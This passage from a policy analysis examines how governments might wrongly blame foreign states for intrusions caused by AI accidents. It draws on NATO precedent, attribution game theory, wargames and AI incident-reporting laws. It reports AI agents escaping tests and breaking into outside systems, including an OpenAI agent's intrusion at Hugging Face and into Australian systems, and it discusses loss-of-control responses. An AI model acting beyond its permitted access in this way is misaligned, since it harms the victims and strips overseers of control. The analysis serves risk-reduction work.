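But 20 days may be too short for an AI accident. If the allies of a country in Australia's position had settled the question 21 days after the intrusion, as NATO did in 2001, they would have done so on 10 July. OpenAI had logged the incident by 12 August, but it is not known whether it had done so by 10 July. NATO also had to establish only who had directed the 2001 attack, since nobody doubted that the hijackers meant to kill. After an AI accident, the allies would need to ask whether anybody had directed it.

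### Albania, 2022

No country is known to have come closer to invoking Article 5 over hacking than Albania, a NATO member. On 15 July 2022 hackers attacked its government's systems and forced it to suspend online public services. Almost eight weeks later Prime Minister Edi Rama said that the investigation had found "indisputable evidence" of Iranian sponsorship, and broke off relations with Iran. Iran denied involvement. Albania did not invoke Article 5, but Rama later said that his government had considered it, according to Politico's *Albania weighed invoking NATO’s Article 5 over Iranian cyberattack* (2022).

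Albania had a weak case under the scale and effects test. In the statement reproduced by USIP, an American research institute, Rama said that the damage was minimal compared with the attackers' goals and that all systems were working again. His government considered Article 5 anyway, which shows that leaders under attack may not start from the legal threshold.

NATO responded the day after Rama's announcement. The allies expressed solidarity, said they would consider "possible collective responses" to cyber threats in general, and wrote that they "acknowledge the statements by Albania and other Allies" that blamed Iran. A 2021 NATO statement used almost the same wording when some members blamed China for the hacking of Microsoft's Exchange email software. This wording acknowledges an accusation without making it, so allies with doubts can sign, and the alliance has little to withdraw if the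 accusation is later discredited.

Codreanu, in an article on the case, called NATO's response rather vague. That is a fair complaint for a country that had been attacked, but the vagueness would have been useful if the real cause had been an accident. It did not restrain individual members, however, and the United States imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry the next day.

### Other defence treaties

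| Commitment | What sets it off | What the parties promise | Invoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, Article 5 | Armed attack on a member in Europe or North America | The action each thinks necessary | 2001 |
| EU, Article 42(7) | Armed aggression on a member's territory | Aid "by all the means in their power" | 2015 |
| US and Japan, 1960 | Armed attack on either in territory that Japan administers | To act against the common danger | Never |
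| US and Australia (ANZUS), 1951 | Armed attack on either in the Pacific area | To act against the common danger | 2001 |
| US and Philippines, 1951 | Armed attack on either in the Pacific area | To act against the common danger | Never |

The EU's clause is worded more strongly than NATO's, but each government still chooses what help to give, and neutral members such as Ireland and Austria can keep to their own policies. France invoked the clause after the terrorist attacks in Paris in November 2015. The other members gave their political support the day France invoked it, and France then arranged practical help with each of them separately.

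The EU also has a solidarity clause, Article 222 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers terrorist attacks and natural or man-made disasters. This is probably the best legal basis for helping a member after an AI accident. A blackout is a man-made disaster whoever caused it, so the other members could send generators and engineers without first deciding whether it was an attack.

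America's Pacific treaties leave each party to act through its own constitutional processes, so they don't oblige Washington to fight either. In 2011 the United States and Australia agreed to consult each other after a cyberattack that threatened either country's security. In 2019 the United States and Japan said that a cyberattack could in certain circumstances be an armed attack under their treaty, and that they would decide case by case. In their 2023 guidelines, Washington and Manila recognised that threats may arise in cyberspace, but their clearest promise concerns armed attacks on ships, aircraft and armed forces, including in the South China Sea.

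### Do allies slow things down or push them on?

Requiring consensus is a weaker safeguard against a mistaken accusation when the allies all rely on the same evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a member makes a wrong accusation and each of the 31 other allies has a 5% chance of spotting the mistake and objecting. If they all examine the evidence independently, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.95³¹, or about 80%. If they all rely on the same briefing and reason in the same way, the chance may be little better than 5%. The allies based their decision of October 2001 on an American briefing, and after most cyberattacks a few countries have far better intelligence than the rest. The chance of an objection is therefore probably nearer the bottom of that range than the top, unless some allies insist on seeing the logs themselves.

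Alliance politics also makes it hard to object. Robertson asked in 2001 what the self-defence clause had meant if it did not apply at such a moment. An ally that questions the evidence while the victim is burying its dead may look as if it is trying to escape its obligations. NATO's leaders reaffirmed an "ironclad commitment" to Article 5 at a summit in Ankara in July 2026 (NATO, 2026). Such promises deter real attackers, but they also make it harder for an ally to ask for a delay.

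The past cases do not settle how well the allies would handle a wrong accusation. The United States was right to blame al-Qaeda, and Albania was probably right to blame Iran. The closest test was Przewodów, where the correction came within a day, before NATO had to decide anything.

NATO's need for consensus probably makes it unlikely that the alliance would go to war over an AI accident. Pressure for solidarity would more likely produce a quick joint statement than an attack, and a government that wanted to take military action would have to persuade cautious members with a lot to lose. But the victim can still use force without NATO's agreement, and so can any ally that agrees to help it, as the United States and Britain did in Afghanistan.

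There are even fewer checks on invoking a collective-defence commitment in the Pacific. If patients died in a Manila hospital because a Chinese company's AI agent had escaped from a test, and the Philippine government blamed Beijing, it would need to convince only Washington. Many US officials have spent years preparing for a Chinese attack on infrastructure.

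## How do leaders respond when they do not know who did it?

A government that does not know who attacked it has to decide how much doubt to accept before punishing someone. Game theorists have worked out rules for that decision, and American think tanks have run simulated attacks by unknown culprits with current and former officials as players. Some players were ready to act on weaker evidence than the rules would usually allow.

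### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose a government gains B by punishing a guilty state and loses C by punishing an innocent one. B might include deterring the next attack, and C might include whatever the innocent state does in reply. If the probability of guilt is p, retaliation brings an expected gain of p × B and an expected loss of (1 − p) × C. It is better than doing nothing if

p × B > (1 − p) × C.

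Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (B + C) > C, so the government should retaliate only if

p > C ÷ (B + C).

If punishing an innocent state does three times as much harm as punishing a guilty one does good, then B = 1 and C = 3, and the threshold is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. In the earlier invented example, analysts who considered an AI accident put the probability of a state's guilt at 56%, and those who forgot about accidents put it at 89%. The government should hold back if it uses the lower estimate and retaliate if it uses the higher one.

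The threshold rises with the cost of a mistake. These values are invented too:

| Response | B | C | Threshold | At 56% | At 89% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public accusation | 1 | 1 | 50% | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| Sanctions | 1 | 3 | 75% | Hold back | Go ahead |
| Missile strike | 1 | 19 | 95% | Hold back | Hold back |

With these numbers, forgetting about accidents changes the decision only for sanctions. Neither group of analysts is certain enough to justify a missile strike, but both are certain enough to justify an accusation. Ministers can't measure B and C and would argue about them.

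The rule compares acting now with never acting, but a government can also wait. Suppose an AI developer's logs would reveal the truth for certain in three weeks. If the government is 89% confident that a state is responsible, immediate sanctions have an 11% chance of punishing an innocent state, a loss of 3. Waiting avoids an average loss of 0.33, so it is better if the loss from delay is less than about a third of the gain from punishing the right state. That is probably true after a data theft. If an agent is still shutting down hospitals, the loss from delay may be larger, but the government's main problem then is stopping the agent.

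### The price of doing nothing

Doing nothing is also risky, because voters may see it as weakness. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) includes this risk in a model called the blame game. One player decides whether to attack, and the victim then decides whether to blame the attacker.

An attacker is "vulnerable" if blame would hurt it, perhaps because it is open to a counterattack or in a weak diplomatic position. The victim gains g by blaming a vulnerable attacker. Blaming one that isn't vulnerable costs C, since the victim looks powerless or provokes a reply. Staying silent costs n. A victim that can't tell which kind of attacker it faces should blame if

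v > (C − n) ÷ (g + C),

where v is the chance that the attacker is vulnerable.

Here v is not the probability of guilt, although this formula looks like the retaliation threshold with n subtracted. The victim in the blame game can be sure who attacked and still sensibly say nothing. Edwards and colleagues give the example of Syria, which did not immediately acknowledge that Israel had destroyed a nuclear facility Syria was building. Blaming Israel without being able to punish it would only have shown Syria's weakness.

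The same algebra works with the probability of guilt in place of v. With B = 1 and C = 3, a harm of 1 from staying silent lowers the threshold for sanctions from 75% to 50%. The careful analysts' estimate of 56% is then high enough for sanctions, so considering an accident no longer protects the innocent state. If silence would hurt a government as much as a wrong accusation, the threshold is zero and it would accuse somebody without any evidence. Public outcry may therefore be as dangerous as bad forensics, because it makes silence more harmful to the government.

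Edwards and colleagues also asked when an accident could end a peace between two countries. This happens only if the victim wrongly blames the other country and attacks it, and the other country then finds it worthwhile to attack back.

They also warn about rivals with very unequal skill at tracing attacks. A country that expects to be attacked and can't tell by whom has little to lose by striking early, so peace is more stable if both sides are good at tracing attacks. This suggests that the United States would be safer if Chinese investigators could recognise an American AI accident.

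### How attackers hide behind each other

The blame game has one suspect, but an investigator usually has several. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender facing any number of possible attackers. The defender sees an imperfect clue about whether an attack happened and who was behind it, then decides whom to punish. Punishing a guilty suspect raises the defender's payoff by y, and punishing an innocent one lowers it by 1 − y. The defender should therefore retaliate against a suspect only if it believes the probability of that suspect's guilt is above 1 − y, which is again the retaliation threshold. If y is 0.25, the threshold is 75%.

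The model separates three mistakes:

- **False alarm:** the defender sees an attack when nobody attacked. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be after its voter database. The intruders were testers hired by the party's own Michigan branch.
- **Detection failure:** the defender misses a real attack. Iranian engineers blamed faulty parts and incompetence while Stuxnet, a computer worm, was wrecking their uranium centrifuges.
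- **Misidentification:** the defender blames the wrong attacker.

If one hostile country begins to attack more often, the defender suspects it more after every incident and suspects the others less. The others notice that they are less likely to face punishment, so they attack more too. Deterring one country therefore depends on what all the others are doing.

Better detection can be harmful. In a worked example, Iran faces two possible attackers, Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates if it is more than 75% sure which one attacked. It fails to detect a third of all attacks. Some Saudi attacks look Israeli, but Israeli attacks never look Saudi, so Iran is certain that Saudi Arabia is responsible for any attack that looks Saudi. After an attack that looks Israeli, it is 76% sure that Israel did it, which is just enough for it to retaliate.

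Iran then improves its sensors and detects every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. Iran can no longer be sure that attacks that look Saudi came from Saudi Arabia, so it stops retaliating for them. Saudi Arabia, which no longer fears punishment, attacks at every opportunity. More of the attacks that look Israeli are now Saudi, so Iran's confidence about those falls below 75% as well, and it stops retaliating for any attack.

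Evidence that identifies an attacker with certainty can also make attacks more likely. Suppose American analysts discover a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use. Finding it in an intrusion proves that North Korea was responsible, but an intrusion without it now looks more like a false alarm, so the United States becomes less willing to retaliate. In this example, the chance that North Korea attacks rises from 25% to 33%.

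Baliga and colleagues did not consider AI accidents, but in their model an accident would work like a false alarm, because the defender would see an intrusion that no state chose to carry out. Accidents could then weaken deterrence of real attackers. If a defender must be at least 75% sure that a state was responsible for retaliation to be worthwhile, it should not retaliate once there is more than one accident for every three state operations that look the same. States might come to rely on this restraint, and they could claim that their own attacks were accidents.

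In the model, by contrast, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence. A government that learns to recognise accidents can be more confident that the remaining intrusions are attacks, so it can avoid punishing innocent states without weakening deterrence.

Giving the defender a milder weapon can weaken deterrence, because the defender will be tempted to use that weapon whenever it is unsure who is responsible. But a mild response is preferable if the culprit may be an escaped research agent.

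In the model, the defender's best policy is to commit in advance to hitting back harder after some kinds of evidence, but not all. It may do best to hit back less often when the evidence is very ambiguous. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), a plain-language version by the same researchers, recommends aggressive retaliation when an attack's origins are clear and forbearance when they aren't.

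The model's game ends when the defender retaliates, so an innocent state's reply appears only as part of a fixed penalty for mistaken retaliation. If each reply makes the next one more likely, a mistake could do much more harm than this penalty reflects, and the threshold for retaliating could be much higher too.

### Twenty-six deaths in Los Angeles

RAND, an American research organisation, ran an exercise in 2025 close to the situation these models describe. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. In each run, 11 to 14 people spent two hours playing the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis.

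In the first half of the game, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody can tell the players who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control did it and are now spreading through the world's computer systems and taking over factories.

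The players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspect | Preferred response | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat it as an act of war, and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent spreading | Essential partner |

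Players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing for close cooperation against a runaway agent. If it wrongly blamed China in the first week, it could have lost the partner it needed in the second. The players also discussed steps that would make sense whoever was responsible.

Players also worried about further attacks, and said that uncertainty about them would push them towards more aggressive responses. This could make accidents more likely to escalate, because an agent that keeps running produces a steady series of new incidents, which could easily look like a continuing campaign. Players asked for a way to tell whether an AI agent's attack was accidental or intentional, which the government does not reliably have.

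Smith and colleagues do not report how many players suspected China in the first half, or whether any group would have acted against it before learning who was responsible. The exercise therefore shows how much depends on attribution, but not how often officials would get it wrong. Attribution was also easier for the players because someone told them the answer after a week, while OpenAI needed 11 days to discover its own role at Hugging Face. The exercise was also part of a series called Day After AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most intellectual work), which gave players good reason to consider a rogue AI.

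The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a similar workshop held in Washington that April. Its players faced ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company, then signs of foreign interference. The institute did not publish their decisions. One player complained afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for the situation.

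### "Are we at war?"

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran three games in which the damage and the confidence in attribution varied. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, September 2025) reports the results. Experts from government, industry, universities and think tanks again played the Principals Committee. After each game, the researchers asked whether the United States was at war.

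| Suspect | What happened | Deaths | Confidence | Said "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | A blackout in midwinter, as Russia renewed its war in Ukraine | A few, indirectly | Very low | 6 of 10 |
| China | Poisoned tap water in Chicago, during a blockade of Taiwan | Tens | Low | 9 of 11 |
| Iran | A breach of the Hoover Dam | Thousands | High | 8 of 9 |

The Russia game is the most relevant to a mistaken accusation. One security firm was highly confident that the Russian government had caused the blackout. Another blamed activist hackers, possibly in Romania, and the NSA had not reached a view. Some players wanted to name Russia and start retaliating anyway. One said "we should be willing to jump the gun", because waiting might invite another attack. Others argued that they could not ask allies to support using force on such evidence. A few wanted to be able to back down if the culprits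 turned out to be criminals.

Six of the ten players thought the country was at war with Russia, a nuclear power that might have had nothing to do with the blackout. Their proposals were milder than that belief might suggest. They considered attacking Russian mercenaries in Africa, moving an aircraft carrier group and sending more troops to Poland, and some objected even to moving forces, in case Moscow misread it. Against Iran, by contrast, players quickly called for military strikes, and one suggestion was to sink its whole navy.

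Confident attribution may lead to force and doubt to restraint, but Harding and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of attribution from the effects of the death toll and the opponent's strength. The Iranian attack killed far more people than the others, and Iran was the weakest of the three opponents.

Their most worrying finding for an AI accident is that players did not ask about the attacker's intent. When the researchers raised it, most players in all three games said it didn't matter. "We have to deal with results," said one in the Iran game. In the China game, the player acting as chief of staff inferred intent from the damage, reasoning that anyone who puts lye into drinking water knows people will die. That inference is reasonable for a human attacker, but an AI agent may add the lye without anyone having wanted to poison the water. A real report of a lye attack,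 at Oldsmar in 2021, probably came from an employee's mistake.

None of the players quoted in the report suggests that the damage could be an accident. But the players had been told about a hostile state's moves in Ukraine, Taiwan or the Middle East, so they had less reason than a real committee might to wonder whether it was deliberate.

In some cases, practical obstacles slowed the players down more than doubt did. Those who wanted to respond to Russia with a cyberattack learned from the game's intelligence chiefs that preparing one would take weeks, which annoyed several of them. If an escaped AI agent had been responsible, those weeks might have given its developer enough time to find it, although they would not have been enough in Australia.

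### Do people hold back after cyberattacks?

Surveys and larger wargames are more reassuring. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found in 2019 that Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. To test this, Schneider had each respondent read one of nine scenarios about an attack on an American power plant, according to slides published by the research company NSI (2018). The attack was cyber, conventional or nuclear, and its effects ranged from economic damage to deaths.

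It isn't clear why people hold back. *Responding to Uncertainty*, which summarises the finding, notes that cyber and conventional terrorism have similar psychological effects, so the reason is probably not a lack of fear. The paper attributes the restraint mainly to covertness. If people are less keen to retaliate because they are less sure whom to blame, their restraint should protect innocent states quite well, but only until a government wrongly announces that it is sure who was responsible.

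An earlier survey of 800 people, reported in The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), found a similar reluctance. About 52% chose to calm the crisis, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% wanted escalatory offensive action. In the accompanying wargames, players representing Beijing preferred to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments.

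*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) uses much more data, from 394 plays of a game called Tantalus with 1,090 players. Each player picks an action, hears any threats from the others and may then change plans, so the researchers can see when a threat works. Threats stopped planned cyberattacks about as often as conventional ones. Yet players made far fewer threats to deter cyberattacks, apparently because they saw such attacks as inevitable.

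Booth and Reddie regret this because governments are leaving an effective tool unused. For AI accidents, though, the habit may be helpful, because a government that has publicly promised to punish the next intrusion will find it hard to hold back if that intrusion is ambiguous.

Uncertainty does not seem to lead players to use nuclear weapons either. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame with 580 players to test whether fear of hacked nuclear systems would lead to early strikes. That fear gave players no immediate reason to strike first. Overconfidence was the bigger danger, because players who trusted their own hacking abilities planned more aggressive campaigns against the other side's weapons. This matches the threshold arithmetic, in which the danger comes from an analyst who is 89% confident but should be only 56% confident.

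This restraint may not last through a serious crisis. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that optimists and pessimists about cyber conflict are both partly right, because its effects depend on the political situation. An intrusion may relieve tension when relations are fairly calm but help start a war when one already seems close. The CSIS results are consistent with this. Players in the China game did not think the poisoned water, the blockade or the disrupted military communications amounted to war on its own, but nine of the eleven thought the combination did. An AI accident during a blockade of Taiwan would be part of such a combination, whatever its cause.

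### What can a room of ten people show?

Very few people voted in the CSIS games, so the percentages are imprecise. If the ten players in the Russia game had been a random sample of American policymakers, a vote of 60% would be compatible with a true share from about 26% to 88%. The differences between the three games could easily be due to chance. The real uncertainty is even larger because the players had spent the game persuading each other, which makes each game closer to a single observation than to ten.

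RAND's four runs have a similar problem, because 33 of the 50 participants were analysts and the other 17 were current or former government principals or staff. In one run, nine of the twelve participants were junior analysts, who may well think differently from a defence secretary who has been through real crises.

The surveys avoid the problem of small samples. With 800 respondents, the margin of error on a result of 52% is only about 3.5 percentage points. But the respondents were people doing paid tasks online, not officials who sit on the Principals Committee. Researchers can recruit people more like those officials, but it is hard to get many of them.

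Players in a wargame don't bear the consequences of their decisions, which might make them bolder than real leaders. They also don't have grieving families on television demanding an answer, which might make them calmer. It isn't obvious which effect is larger. The Atlantic Council's work on how wargames go wrong lists ten elements, from the scenario to the audience, and explains how a weakness in any of them can spoil the result. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) makes a related point about AI and nuclear weapons: uncertainty about AI could make leaders more cautious instead of more aggressive, and there is not yet enough evidence to tell.

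Small games are much more useful for identifying possible reactions than for measuring how common they are. One group is enough to show that experienced people can call a blackout an act of war without knowing who caused it, or that they may not think to ask whether it was intentional. If four groups independently face the same conflict between confronting China and cooperating with it, that is decent evidence that real officials would face it too. No number of such groups could establish how often officials would wrongly retaliate.

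Harding and colleagues would like to run 30 to 40 more games, varying the number of deaths, the opponent's strength and the confidence in attribution separately. With little extra work, they could also tell half of the groups, before they start, that AI agents have broken into other people's systems by accident. The other half would show whether officials consider that possibility without a reminder.

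## What should be checked before a government responds?

Players in the CSIS wargames didn't ask whether anyone had meant to cause the damage until the researchers raised it. A procedure that officials had rehearsed beforehand would make sure that somebody asked. Existing proposals cover different parts of such a procedure, and they fit together in roughly this order:

1. **Defend.** Block the intruder and protect other systems, using steps that make sense whoever is responsible.
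2. **Search the logs.** Ask AI developers whether the intruder was one of their agents.
3. **Argue for an accident.** Give a separate team of analysts the job of making that case.
4. **Contact the suspected state.** Tell it what happened and ask for help before accusing it.
5. **Decide.** Compare the remaining doubt with the harm that a mistaken response would do.

Officials could start the first three checks on the same day, but at present they would mostly be improvising. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when losing control of an AI system should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers write escalation procedures and practise them.

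### Defend first

In RAND's exercise, players looked for "no-regret" responses, which they would want no matter who was behind the attack. Smith and colleagues list strengthening cyberdefences for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker may have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles. Finding the flaw that the intruder used also helps, because a government that has fixed it can more easily wait before responding.

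These steps can still do harm. Cutting a hospital off from its network may hurt patients whether or not there is an attacker. Players also doubted that the American government could quickly shut down selected systems, because private companies run them and foreign companies make many of the devices.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends *circuit-breakers* for accidental loss of control. These are automatic shutdowns, prepared in advance and easy to reverse, like the halts that stop trading when share prices fall too fast. For an AI system that deliberately resists control, the paper recommends gradual escalation, which senior officials must authorise. Officials need to know which kind of incident they face to choose between the two, but the framework doesn't cover verification, though Gruetzemacher calls it crucial. It seems safer to begin with the reversible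 measures, since officials can add harsher ones later.

Defensive steps are appropriate regardless of who caused the incident only if a government takes them on its own territory. If it disabled a server in the suspected country and that country was innocent, the country would see the action as an attack.

### Search the logs

In the invented example, analysts who considered an accident put the probability of a state attack at 56% and of an accident at 37%. Suppose the government then asks AI developers to search their records, which would reveal 80% of accidents, and they find nothing. The search would miss 20% of accidents, so the product for an accident falls from 0.080 to 0.016. The probability of a state attack rises to 0.120 ÷ (0.120 + 0.015 + 0.016), or about 79%, and the probability of an accident falls to about 11%.

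With the earlier invented values, the threshold for sanctions was 75%, so a search that finds nothing could justify sanctions that the careful analysts would otherwise have advised against. Before the search, there was also about a 30% chance (0.37 × 0.80) that it would uncover an accident and spare an innocent state from punishment.

Developers would need to know what to look for to find 80% of accidents. OpenAI came across the Australian intrusion while reviewing billions of runs, and that review took weeks at best. A victim can narrow the search by supplying the times of the intrusion, the names of the copied files and the stolen passwords. Stolen credentials led OpenAI to Hugging Face in July.

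Developers would also have to cooperate. If half of all accidents came from foreign companies that refused to search, the overall success rate would fall to 40%. Finding nothing would then raise the probability that a state was responsible to only about 66%, which is too low for sanctions.

### Make someone argue for an accident

Analysts who have followed a hostile state for years may consider the accident theory only as a formality. A separate team with access to the same raw evidence could assume there was an accident and work out what else should be true. For example, if an AI agent was looking for test answers, it probably tried other places where they might be. If nobody finds traces of those attempts, the accident theory becomes weaker.

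American officials did something similar before the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in 2011. Some CIA analysts were about 95% sure that he was there. A separate team looked for weaknesses in the case and gave estimates as low as 40%. Bin Laden was there, so the lower estimates were less accurate, but President Obama made his decision knowing how much the experts disagreed.

Colleagues can discount assigned critics because they are only doing their job. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth found in experiments that people think harder when they face someone who really disagrees. The team should therefore include some analysts who actually suspect an accident, if there are any.

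### Tell the suspect before accusing it

Governments have agreed, at least on paper, to be careful about attribution. Under a UN norm from 2015, states should "consider all relevant information" after a cyber incident, including the wider context, the difficulty of attribution and the extent of the consequences. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour in Cyberspace* (2021) explains how to apply the norm. Experts from 25 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, adopted the report by consensus.

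The experts advise a victim state to examine the incident's technical features, scale and impact, and to consult the other state before reaching a conclusion. The victim should notify the state that the activity is coming from, which should acknowledge the message and make "every reasonable effort" to help establish whether anyone broke international law. Under the experts' guidance, sending a notification does not imply that the other state is to blame, and acknowledging it does not imply agreement, so the two governments can exchange facts before either has taken a public position. The experts also say that states should substantiate their accusations.

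The norm is voluntary. The experts wrote about "malicious" incidents, and their list of things to consider doesn't mention intent, so a government could follow their advice carefully without asking whether anyone intended the intrusion.

In *Non-Escalatory Attribution of International Cyber Incidents*, a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, Kastelic (2022) argues that governments should talk to the accused state before imposing even penalties that need no legal justification, such as expulsions, so that it can challenge the evidence and offer its own. Raising the matter privately usually strains relations less than a public accusation. Kastelic also warns that politicians can cause a misattribution by deciding who is responsible before investigators have finished.

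Contacting a guilty state alerts it that the victim has found its hackers, and it can then erase evidence or change its methods. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that players considered whether to share threat information only with trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. A government can limit the damage by copying its evidence first and revealing only what a developer would need for a search.

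### Reporting deadlines start too late

If developers reported accidents promptly, a government might never suspect another state. California's law (text on the legal site Counsel Stack) gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. New York will allow only 72 hours, starting in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by Pozza, Scott and White.

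Two bills in Congress would create national rules for reporting AI incidents. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would allow seven days to report an incident, and the rival *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would allow 72 hours. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a 24-hour limit, modelled partly on the rules for aviation and nuclear power. Ortega would also give a government agency access to the AI system to find the cause.

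The last column of the table applies each deadline to the Australian case, assuming that the rule covered it and that OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 12 August, the latest possible date.

| Rule | Status | Time allowed after discovery | Latest report, in days after the intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | In force | 15 days | 69 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | 7 days | 61 |
| New York | From January 2027 | 72 hours | 57 |
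| FRONTIER Act | Bill | 72 hours | 57 |
| Ortega | Proposal | 24 hours | 55 |
| What OpenAI did | | | 83 |

Even the strictest of these rules would have produced a report on day 55, while in the Sony case the United States imposed sanctions on day 39. Shortening the deadline from 15 days to one saves two weeks, but OpenAI may have taken almost eight weeks to discover the intrusion. Because the deadline starts only when the developer discovers the intrusion, these rules can't replace a search that starts when the victim discovers it. CNAS recommends that developers also report how they monitor their own models, which would at least show governments which companies are likely to notice an accident late.

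Deadlines are shorter when someone's life is in danger. California requires developers who discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the same rule in New York, and the FRONTIER Act has a similar provision.

California's AI law did not apply to the Hugging Face intrusion. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, said at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold". Similar breakouts that Anthropic and Meta disclosed that summer did not trigger the law either,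 according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

That threshold may be reasonable for a law about catastrophic risks, but an agent that quietly copies files from a defence ministry injures nobody, and a government might blame such an accident on a foreign state. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover a model's attempts to get into systems without permission, though it exempts some behaviour that a test was designed to provoke. A company might try to use that exemption after an accident like the one at Hugging Face, since ExploitGym was a test of hacking. Ortega's proposal covers only models already available to the public, so it would not have covered the internal agent in Australia.

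California's reporting rules and the two bills would send the information to American authorities. They don't require a developer to tell a foreign victim, so the Australian government would have depended on US federal or California officials to pass the news on.

Some provisions of the bills would be useful in a crisis. The AI Incident Reporting Act would allow incomplete first reports, let the government share them with intelligence agencies, and stop officials from using them to punish the developer. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers name three people whom the government can contact, so officials could try the others if one is unavailable.

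### What if it really is an attack?

Checking first may give a real attacker more time. The government can avoid much of this risk by blocking the intruder while it checks, since blocking doesn't depend on knowing who sent it. But if attackers keep finding new ways into a power grid, defence may fail, leaving pressure on the state behind them as the only way to end the campaign. The government may then have to act before its search is complete. Setting a time limit at the start would help, perhaps a few days for a continuing attack and several weeks for a theft that is over.

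Delay might also weaken deterrence. Kastelic cites Belgium, which treats formal attribution as a way to discourage attackers, and a slow response could look like a lack of resolve. But governments usually take long enough to impose penalties that they could fit in a three-week search first, and in the model by Baliga and colleagues, recognising false alarms strengthens deterrence. While it investigates, a government can make a conditional promise to respond, much as NATO did in 2001.

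The hardest objection to answer is that states will learn to call their attacks accidents. Governments have told this kind of lie before. After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May 1960, NASA announced that a weather research plane had gone missing after its pilot reported trouble with his oxygen. Two days after NASA's statement, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, exposed the lie by revealing that the pilot was alive, which he had withheld until then.

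Holding back evidence to expose a false story, as Khrushchev did, would work less well with an AI agent. A state that sent the agent has genuine logs of what it did, so the state can match any detail that the victim has kept secret. It would still have to forge evidence of an innocent purpose. Anyone who claims it was an accident should therefore have to produce the agent's original instructions, along with records of earlier test runs, staff messages and computing bills from the same project. Forging all of these consistently would be difficult, though a capable intelligence service might manage it.

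Suppose the analysts in the invented example have ruled out criminals, which leaves a 60% chance of a state operation and a 40% chance of an accident. The suspected state says that one of its companies lost control of an agent. If guilty and innocent states are equally likely to say this, the claim alone doesn't change the probabilities. The victim then demands records. Suppose an innocent state could produce convincing ones 70% of the time, and a guilty state could forge them 5% of the time. If convincing records arrive, the probability of an accident rises to 0.28 ÷ (0.28 + 0.03), or about 90%. If they don't, the probability of a state operation rises to about 83%, which is high enough for sanctions.

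If the other side says the incident was an accident, the victim can also insist that it stop the agent, delete the stolen data, warn any other victims and pay for the damage. A guilty state that did all this would lose much of what it had gained.

Some claims of an accident are partly true. In February 2023 China said that a balloon over the United States was a civilian weather airship that the wind had blown off course. American officials called it a spy balloon and shot it down. The Pentagon later said that the balloon had not collected intelligence while crossing the country, and General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, suggested that the wind had carried it there. An intelligence agency's AI agent could similarly stray from the network it was sent to spy on into a hospital's network. The agency could prove the accident only by admitting to the spying, so it would probably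 offer no proof, and the victim would wrongly conclude that the attack on the hospital was deliberate.

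## What can Cold War risk-reduction agreements teach?

A government that wants to explain an accident needs a contact on the other side, and its message will be easier to believe if both sides agreed beforehand on when to send one. The United States and the Soviet Union made such arrangements for nuclear accidents, missile launches and encounters at sea. Six agreements are most relevant here.

| Year | Agreement | Main duty |
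|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Hotline | Keep a direct line open between the two leaders |
| 1971 | Accidents Measures Agreement | Report accidental or unexplained nuclear incidents at once |
| 1972 | Incidents at Sea Agreement | Keep ships and aircraft at a safe distance and stage no mock attacks |
| 1987 | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Run an office in each capital to exchange treaty notices |
| 1988 | Launch-notification agreement | Announce launches of long-range missiles at least 24 hours ahead |
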